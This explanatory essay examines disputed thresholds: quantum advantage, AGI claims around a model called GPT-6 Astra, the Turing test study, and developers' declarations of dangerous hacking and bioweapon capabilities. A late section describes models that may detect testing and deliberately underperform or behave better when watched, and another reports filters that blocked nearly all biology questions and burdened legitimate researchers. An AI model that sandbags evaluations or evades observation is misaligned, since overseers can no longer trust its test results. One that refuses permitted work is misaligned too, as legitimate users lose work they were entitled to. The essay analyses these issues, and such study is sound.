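Claimants can do the reverse and lower a standard they have failed to meet. Hagar accuses quantum computing researchers of this. In Hagar's account, the measure was scaling in 1990, when Itamar Pitowsky asked whether quantum physics could make hard problems tractable, but had become running time by 2019. In August 2023 a paper proposed to "redefine advantage in an energy efficiency context", and in January 2026 researchers at the company Quandela and ETH Zurich defined an energetic advantage as using less energy per sample than the best known classical method. Hagar argues that each shift made an advantage easier to claim, and calls the move to energy "a marketing instrument".

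The first shift passes the tests fairly well. In 2012, seven years before Google's experiment, Preskill described the goal as a task beyond ordinary computers, and researchers still treat growth with problem size as a separate, open question. The timing of the second shift looks worse, since classical programs had caught up with Sycamore by 2023. But the Quandela paper's title includes the phrase "before Computational Advantage", which makes clear that the new standard is easier than the old one. Hagar's charge applies less to the researchers than to companies whose press releases describe such a result simply as "quantum advantage".

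Critics of quantum computing have changed the standard too. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Advantage Has Likely Been Achieved*, which summarises Hangleiter's case, points out that Preskill's definition did not require the task to be useful. After the first experiments, people began to ask for results that were also verifiable, robust against new classical algorithms and, ideally, economically relevant. Critics who grant that Google met Preskill's definition but object that the result was useless are asking a new question. If they had accepted that definition and now deny that Google met it because the task was useless, they are changing the definition after the fact. An investor who only ever cared about useful results has not changed standards.

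The original standard was that no ordinary computer could do the task, so a simulation that runs on existing hardware is evidence under that standard. The Quantum Insider therefore goes too far when it also describes people as shifting the standard by treating better classical simulations as invalidating the early experiments. Hangleiter's definition of the sampling task also came after the experiments, although it makes the claim harder to establish.

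### New versions of ARC-AGI

ARC Prize does well by the same criteria. François Chollet, who designed the first version of its benchmark, defined intelligence in 2019 as efficiency at acquiring new skills, and later versions try to measure more of that. The designers publish the rules and the human baseline at launch, and they themselves report when a model does well. They do not treat a high score as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. After testing GPT-6 Astra, they wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

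However, the designers choose puzzles that AI finds hard, so AI will do badly on nearly every new version at first. A low score at launch shows that puzzles AI finds hard exist, but not how common they are among the tasks people do. A commentator who cites whichever version AI currently fails, and drops it once a model succeeds, is moving the goalposts even if the designers are not.

### GPT-4.5 passes the Turing test

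Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge exchange typed messages with a person and a machine and try to pick out the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. The judge chatted with both witnesses at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. Some of the AI models had instructions to adopt a persona, a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Over 1,023 games, judges picked the machine as the human this often:

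| System | Judged human |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a model as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. As with Microsoft's parity claim, a small study makes this standard easier to meet. LLaMa with the persona won 45% of its 108 games with undergraduates. The standard error was about 5 percentage points, so the shortfall was not significant. GPT-4.5's result doesn't have this problem, because its 73% win rate is well above half and was similar in both groups of participants.

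A perfect imitation of a person would be judged human half the time. GPT-4.5 was judged human 73% of the time, so judges could evidently detect some difference between it and the real people, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it. The study is good evidence that a model can fool people in a short chat, but poor evidence about intelligence. GPT-4o did slightly worse than ELIZA, a far simpler program, and the persona doubled GPT-4.5's rate without making the model any more capable. The median game had eight messages. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged a witness to be human because it had made a mistake.

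Turing predicted that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without the persona, since judges identified it correctly 64% of the time. This came about 25 years later than Turing had expected.

Scientific American notes that the 2025 Turing test result barely made the news and offers this as a sign of shifting standards, but many critics had not changed theirs. Jones and Bergen cite objections from 1964 and 1995 that the test might be too easy because judges are fallible, and others from 2000 that it might be too hard because the machine has to deceive. People who had objected that the test might be too easy could ignore the 2025 result without changing their position, but those who had used the test as their standard for machine intelligence would need to explain why they ignore it.

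### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026, a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a data scientist argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that human-level AI had arrived (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argue that general intelligence can't require knowing everything or mastering every field, because no human has done either. They also argue that it doesn't require a human-like brain or superhuman ability.

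What remains is breadth across subjects and real competence within them. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation, the second is expert work such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues think leading language models had reached the first two, and they point out that hardly any people reach the third. We credit other people with general intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, so they would judge machines in the same way. (The Riemann hypothesis proof, nine months later, looks like third-level work, though only in mathematics and with a mathematician's guidance.)

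They also answer several objections with comparisons, mostly to people. Language models make things up, but people have false memories. Models need far more data than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to learn plays no worse than one who took a year. Models lack bodies, but Stephen Hawking's intelligence did not depend on what his body could do. Models do not set their own goals, but neither would an oracle that answered every question correctly.

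The replies fall into two groups, depending on whether they object to the standard or to the evidence.

Daniel Story, in a comment collected in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out a shift in the standard. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. If controlling a body is partly a cognitive task, their definition includes it. They can answer that "almost all" leaves room for exceptions, or that motor control isn't cognitive, but their claim then becomes narrower than "human-level intelligence" suggests. In the same discussion, Will Conner objects that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them. Chen and colleagues concede that models don't do this unprompted, so the two sides disagree only about whether general intelligence requires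 it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues against inferring intelligence from behaviour. A machine that looked up its replies in a table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test without being intelligent. Maudlin grants that the table is impossible in practice. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 100 words, while the visible universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The example proves that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. But since no real machine could hold the table, one that answers well must work some other way, and the example doesn't show that a machine working that way is unintelligent. Maudlin's better argument is that knowing how engineers built a machine is relevant to interpreting what it does, just as a shopper who knows that someone has been making fake fruit should stop judging fruit by a quick look.

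Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, takes that thought further, arguing that we know language models work by statistically predicting the next token, and that this explains their behaviour without reference to intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism cannot fully explain. It is hard to see how any machine could meet this standard, since whatever engineers build will have some mechanism, and a complete theory of the brain would disqualify people as well. Engineers can also know how they trained a model without knowing what it does internally. Leon Bergen, one of the four who wrote the *Nature* article, says of such systems that "we do not understand why we were successful".

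Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for general intelligence. They cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and say that current systems are too brittle and too dependent on human help to meet it. This definition is much older than the models, so it wasn't invented to exclude them. But it was never the only one in use, so choosing another doesn't necessarily lower the standard.

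Their evidence has held up less well. They discounted AI proofs of Erdős problems partly because some of those problems were obscure rather than hard, an objection that doesn't apply to the unit distance conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis. But their main point was about reliability in unfamiliar situations, and even a spectacular proof is little evidence of that.

Gary Marcus, one of the three, has also committed to a test. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. When somebody declared AGI in September, Marcus referred to that list rather than raising a new objection. Critics who commit to a test are much more useful to forecasters than those who are sure that something is still missing.

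### The "AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Brockman left readers to decide for themselves but added, "I think we're there". He did not declare AGI on the company's behalf. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

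Within days Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". It was his second such declaration of the year, and the first had cited the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). Nvidia has a commercial interest, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of its GPUs (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). That interest is a good reason to ask Huang for evidence, though it doesn't suggest he was wrong.

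Of the five parts of a threshold claim, these statements supplied only an approximate date. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the company has also used "generally smarter than humans". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, in effect asks for the missing parts: which humans the second definition means, at what tasks, and with what tools.

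Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra couldn't. He is probably right, but this is a strict standard, because a single failure would rule out AGI, and plenty of adults fail at things that some eight-year-olds do easily. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

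A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) checked Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the years. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Many of the other tests had never been run on Astra, and for the Turing test the comparison relied on earlier GPT models. The AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI said an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem and Astra had only formalised and checked the proof, so that result is mostly the unreleased model's.

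Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (October 2026) reports a different objection, that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. This is a fair concern about benchmarks in general, but it is weaker for ARC-AGI-3 because the adapter supplied no strategies.

### Why one result cannot settle the question

"AGI" is a meaningful term even though it has no agreed boundary. Chen and colleagues grant that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they note that people clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly lack it. A vague claim is safe to make if it is true under every reasonable definition, and safe to deny if it is false under all of them. If it is true under only some, the answer depends on which definition is used.

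Today's best AI systems are inside a "fuzzy conceptual cloud", past some people's definitions of AGI and well short of others', according to the policy researcher Helen Toner, quoted in *Summits and Goalposts*. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, interviewed several people who have held different definitions for years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas sees generality as separate from skill, so a model can be general and still not very good. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and learn better from less reading.

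| Standard | Proposed by | Met by late 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does things nobody directly trained it to do | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Yes, for years |
| Judges cannot pick out the machine in a short typed chat | Turing | Yes, by 2025 |
| Expert competence in several fields | Chen and colleagues | Yes, by their account |
| At least eight of ten listed tasks | Marcus and Brundage | Not shown |
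| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Not shown |
| Learns better than a person from less reading | Bach | No |

Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, which Brockman publicised, was an important result, but it doesn't change any answer in the last column. Some future result will change one or two of them, but which row to use will still depend on what someone wants the word for. An employer planning for automation should care about the fifth row, and a philosopher of mind may reject the whole list. *Turing cycles* (2026), another reply to Chen and colleagues, goes further and argues that the main problem is the question itself rather than their answer.

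Agreement is still possible. If one system met every standard in the table, the remaining disputes about definitions would matter much less.

### The expert panel

Microsoft and OpenAI once had to settle what counted as AGI because money depended on it. Their partnership began in 2019 and gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI was reached. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the attempts to make that condition workable. According to documents described by The Information, a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants could estimate that figure, but profits don't show how general a system is. A narrow product that sold very well might meet the definition, and a highly capable general system would not meet it if OpenAI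 gave it away.

In October 2025 the companies switched to requiring a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first, while its rights to models and products would last until 2032 regardless of the panel's decision.

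OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft stood to lose, so neither could be trusted to judge. The panel solved that problem, and its verdict would have given the contract a definite event with a date. But the panel could not make the term "AGI" precise. Microsoft's announcement named no members and gave no criteria. Experts chosen from Musser's article could have voted either way on the same evidence, so whoever picked the panel would have had a lot of influence over the result. A verdict would also have bound only the two companies, and would have given Bach no reason to change his mind.

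Limiting what depended on the panel's verdict was probably more useful than creating the panel. The research rights would now expire by 2030 at the latest, even if the panel never agreed.

In February 2026 the companies said the definition and process were unchanged. In April OpenAI (2026) announced a new agreement under which its payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", so they no longer depended on whether a machine was generally intelligent. The announcement did not mention AGI or the panel, and Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, he noted that the term no longer had any contractual effect.

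## Declaring that a model has a dangerous capability

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on whether anyone has built AGI, but other thresholds still affect what AI companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic have each defined levels of ability in areas such as hacking and biological weapons at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards. A company that waits for proof that a model has reached such a level may apply the safeguards too late.

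In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had designed for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections included filters that block dangerous answers and over 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed them, but it "could not rule out the need" because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests. It reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

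If a later study found that Opus 4 gave a would-be weapon maker almost no help, the protections would have been unnecessary. The decision could still have been right, because Anthropic had to make it before anyone knew how much the model would help. Its policy at the time also required the higher standard for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold.

### Four statements that sound alike

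Developers have made four kinds of statement about dangerous capabilities, and different evidence would overturn each.

| Statement | What it asserts | What would overturn it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We cannot rule it out" | The evidence so far leaves a real chance that the model has the capability | Showing that the evidence at the time already excluded it |
| "We treat the model as having it" | The developer applies the safeguards that the capability would require | Showing that the developer did not apply them |
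| "The model has it" | The model can do the dangerous task | Thorough tests in which the model cannot do it |
| "The model does not have it" | No realistic way of using the model achieves the task | One success |

A developer can support the claim that a model has a dangerous capability by showing what the model did, since this is a performance claim. The claim that the model lacks the capability is a limit claim, so a better method could overturn it, just as one could overturn the claim that no ordinary computer can simulate a circuit.

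A developer's wording can change from one model to the next. Anthropic said it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, but it "judged" that Claude Mythos 5.1 had that ability. Only the statement about Mythos 5.1 is clearly a claim about what the model can do.

### What the written thresholds require

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models.

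- CB-1 concerns known weapons. A model meets it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage.
- CB-2 concerns new weapons. A model meets it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle to developing them. A team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs could then do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The weapons in question could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

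Both thresholds are about uplift, which is how much an AI model improves what a person can do compared with the tools they would otherwise use. For CB-2, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of such tools. A fixed date matters because the alternatives keep improving. If a model and a rival released a year later each triple a team's chance of success compared with the tools of 2023, the second adds nothing for a team that already has the first.

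Neither threshold is numerical. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests it will use to determine whether a model has crossed one, so the company decides by judging all the evidence. The policy also has thresholds for sabotage by AI systems and for automated research, but none for hacking.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises the company's threshold for hacking, which is part of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. (A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about to make the software do something it shouldn't.) The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended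 targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's Critical threshold describes what a model can do by itself, whereas Anthropic's weapons thresholds describe how much a model helps people. A model could therefore reach the Critical level even if skilled hackers could already do everything it can.

### How likely must the danger be?

Suppose a developer thinks there is a probability p that its model has a dangerous capability. Let C be the cost of a needless declaration, such as a delayed release and frustrated customers, and L the cost of a missed one. Safeguards cost money even when the danger is real, so L is the harm they would have prevented minus what they would have cost. On average,

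cost of declaring = (1 − p) × C

cost of not declaring = p × L

Declaring is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C / (C + L)

If a missed declaration is 20 times as bad as a needless one (L = 20C), the developer should declare when p is above 1/21 (just under 5%).

A developer that follows this rule will often declare harmless models dangerous. Suppose it evaluates ten models, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it declares all ten dangerous, it should expect nine needless declarations, for a loss of 9C. If it declares none, it should expect to miss one dangerous model, for a loss of 20C. There is also a 35% chance that all ten are harmless, and then the developer will look foolish even though each declaration had the lower expected loss.

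C depends on how precisely the safeguards target dangerous requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology, as it later acknowledged, so much of the burden fell on legitimate researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut those blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring riskier fields such as virology and toxicology. If the whole of C fell by 85% and the narrower filters prevented just as much harm, the probability needed to justify them would fall from about 5% to under 1%, so better filters are a reason to act on weaker evidence.

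The main argument against declaring so readily is that repeated false alarms cost trust. If governments and customers learn to ignore declarations, they may ignore the one that matters. The rule can include this as an extra cost T for each needless declaration:

p > (C + T) / (C + T + L)

With L = 20C and T = 4C, the required probability rises from 5% to 20%, and declaring all ten models in the example becomes worse than declaring none (45C compared with 20C). There is little evidence about how large T is for AI, and missing a real danger would also reduce trust. T should also depend on the wording of the declaration, because a developer that has said only that it cannot rule out a capability has less to retract than one that said its model had it.

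The developer's incentives favor waiting, because it bears most of C while other people would suffer most of L. If the developer counts only a tenth of L, that tenth equals 2C, and it will wait until p exceeds 33%. The trust argument is a good reason to word declarations carefully, but a company that uses it to justify waiting has an incentive to believe it.

### From Opus 4 to GPT-6 Astra

By 2026 Anthropic no longer disputed that its best models could help with known weapons. *Section 2*, an online summary of the safety findings for Claude Mythos Preview, lists CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, as probably crossed in April. The open question became whether a model had crossed CB-2, the threshold for new weapons.

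| Date | Model | Developer's statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Cannot rule out a need for weapons safeguards |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | A leap in hacking ability; CB-1 probably crossed |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 yes, CB-2 no |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1 yes, CB-2 no |
| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cannot rule out Critical hacking ability |
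| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical hacking ability reached |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 yes, CB-2 no |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 still not crossed |

Anthropic repeatedly judged that its models were below the CB-2 threshold, but some of these judgments were uncertain. For Mythos 5, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. For Mythos 5.1, it held the same view "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 gives the more specific reason that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

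Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5, even though it judged that neither model had crossed CB-2. Under the rule, this is the right choice when the probability that a model has crossed the threshold is well below a half but above the level that justifies acting. Readers therefore can't infer from strong safeguards that the developer thinks a model has crossed a threshold.

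Two versions of one model can also have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for hacking and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A declaration that the model has a dangerous capability therefore applies to both, although most users will never see it.

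On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model then still in development, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet new security requirements. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Later evidence that Astra falls short would make the September statement false, but the August one would still be a fair account of what OpenAI knew at the time.

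The final documents confirm the September statement. OpenAI's (2026) system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

OpenAI first cited Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. Because the flaws were public, Astra might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than its predecessor and, during that test, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

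This is strong evidence that Astra can find and exploit new flaws in well-protected software. It is weaker evidence for the rest of OpenAI's definition, which requires "many" systems, because a browser component, a browser and an operating system are only a few examples. The definition also rules out human help, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much guidance the experts gave. OpenAI may have more evidence than it can safely publish. It had something to lose from the declaration, which delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but a reputation for unmatched ability can also attract customers.

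### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public evidence about uplift in biology, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

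For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates, a direct measure of uplift, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

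The other results mostly favoured the AI group, but not by much:

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | Not significant (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | Significant (P = 0.025) |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | Success 1.4 times as likely with AI (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

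The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed each of 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. However, the researchers added the pooled estimate after seeing how few people had finished, and their P values come from one-sided tests, which count only evidence that AI helps. Overall, the models probably helped a little.

Because so few people succeeded, the trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

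This limits how much the null result can say about Anthropic's decision on Opus 4, which was one of the models in the trial. Suppose that in May 2025 a 20% chance that the models would double a novice's odds was reasonable, and that the only alternative was no effect. The trial would miss a real doubling 64% of the time, and if there were no effect it would correctly find nothing about 95% of the time. After a null result, the probability of a doubling becomes

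0.2 × 0.64 / (0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

Using the exact counts lowers it further, to roughly 10%, which is still above the 5% at which a developer should act if L = 20C. The trial would be more reassuring if only a much larger uplift counted as dangerous, but Hong and colleagues point out that there is no agreement on how much uplift matters.

The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The AI group struggled to assemble DNA partly because the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and later models may make fewer of those mistakes. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. More practised users with better tools might have got more help from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the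 worst case.

Better models may not remove some obstacles. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they learned hand skills better by watching someone than by reading instructions. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. And because it tested novices, it has almost no bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams of scientists.

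### The argument about Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the claim that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance.

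Sceptics objected at once that outsiders couldn't test the model. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes one who thought it "smells overhyped" and wanted to know what role people had played in finding the flaws. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host accused of alarmism over the announcement, put the chance at "50/50" that people had overstated the model's abilities (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*). Such doubts are the loss of trust that the rule above refers to, and Anthropic suffered it before anyone knew whether the claim was right.

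In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence. It separately assessed two skills that the announcement had combined, finding flaws and building exploits for them, and reached a different conclusion about each.

The claim about exploits held up. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

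Epoch found two reasons why some people had reported that the two models were about equal. Several early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received in April. Other comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum, so a large difference in ability could hardly show in the scores.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use of its models. If the number of flaws found rises in proportion to spending, an older model would have matched the May figure with 3.6 times the usual budget.

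Two other findings suggest that earlier models were already good at this. According to Epoch, the start-up AISLE claims that even some small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. When Mythos Preview examined curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better than the AI tools the project had used before.

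AISLE's test matches only part of the feat, much as the replies to D-Wave did. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a large program. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 sections contains a serious flaw, and a small model recognises 90% of flaws but also flags 5% of sound sections. If testers show it only the flawed section, it will probably recognise the flaw. If they run it on the whole program, it will also flag about 500 sound sections, and somebody will have to check them all. A model that flagged only 0.1% of sound sections would leave about ten to check.

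Recognising a flaw also doesn't produce an exploit, and the ability to build exploits is the best-supported part of the claim. The two skills are connected, because a model that can build an exploit can use it to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch thinks much of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws comes from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

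AISLE's result still matters to defenders because many cheap models can search different parts of a program at the same time. A defender with enough people to check the results might not need Mythos Preview. AISLE's result refutes the idea that only a model like Mythos could have spotted those flaws, but not the claim that Mythos could find and exploit them by itself.

Attacking a whole network is harder still. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. On one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all ten. But Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The results support the claim that the model was a large step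 forward, but they don't show how dangerous it would be to an organisation with good security.

Some sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which scored similarly to Mythos Preview on several benchmarks, and no catastrophe had followed. This is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, because the scores understated the difference between the models. The lack of a catastrophe also doesn't show what would have happened without safeguards or early repairs. If a declaration prevents harm by leading people to fix their software, it may later look unnecessary because no harm occurred.

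### Why a "not crossed" finding may be reversed

A finding that a model lacks a capability depends on elicitation, meaning how well the testers brought out what the model can do. A weak harness can hide most of an ability, as happened with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its safety tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, and began to track such gaps.

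The number of attempts matters most when a failed attempt takes little time or effort. Suppose a model can break into a certain system in 5% of attempts. It has a 21% chance of failing all 30 attempts in a test, and the testers may then conclude that the model can't break in. An attacker who makes 100 attempts with it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition helps much more in hacking, where software can often check whether an attempt has worked, than in a biology laboratory, where each attempt may take weeks.

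Testers can also mistake a refusal for an inability if they leave the model's safety training in place. To avoid this, Anthropic used a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training in one test of the model's ability to run covert influence campaigns.

Models may also suspect that they are being tested. A model that does could behave better than it would in normal use, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may "increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing", and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of testing "may be more prevalent than we believe". Suspicion alone doesn't lower a score, since a model might try just as hard or harder. But it weakens any conclusion that depends on the model behaving normally, especially in tests of whether a model would misbehave when nobody is watching.

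Some faults in testing make a model look more dangerous than it is. Contamination is one of them, which is why OpenAI didn't rely on Astra's perfect score. Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance instead make "not crossed" findings less reliable, and developers know less about how often these two problems occur.

A correct finding that a model is below a threshold can still go out of date if somebody builds better software around the model. This is most likely when the model fell short because of a few specific weaknesses, as Opus 5.5 did on CB-2, since another program or a specialist might make up for them. New models are a separate risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

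## Writing forecasting questions about disputed thresholds

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which covers new chemical and biological weapons, has no numerical test, so anyone forecasting whether the company's next model will cross it must also forecast how the company will weigh the evidence. A question writer can avoid this by setting a measurable test in advance, but that test may measure the wrong thing.

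The wording of a question can change a forecast more than most news about AI does. A commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, gave estimates ranging from 5% to 80% for whether an "AI-created song" would reach the charts, depending on the judging criteria. The question's title didn't specify whether a song would count if people composed it and an AI sang it, or if AI supplied only a few background loops.

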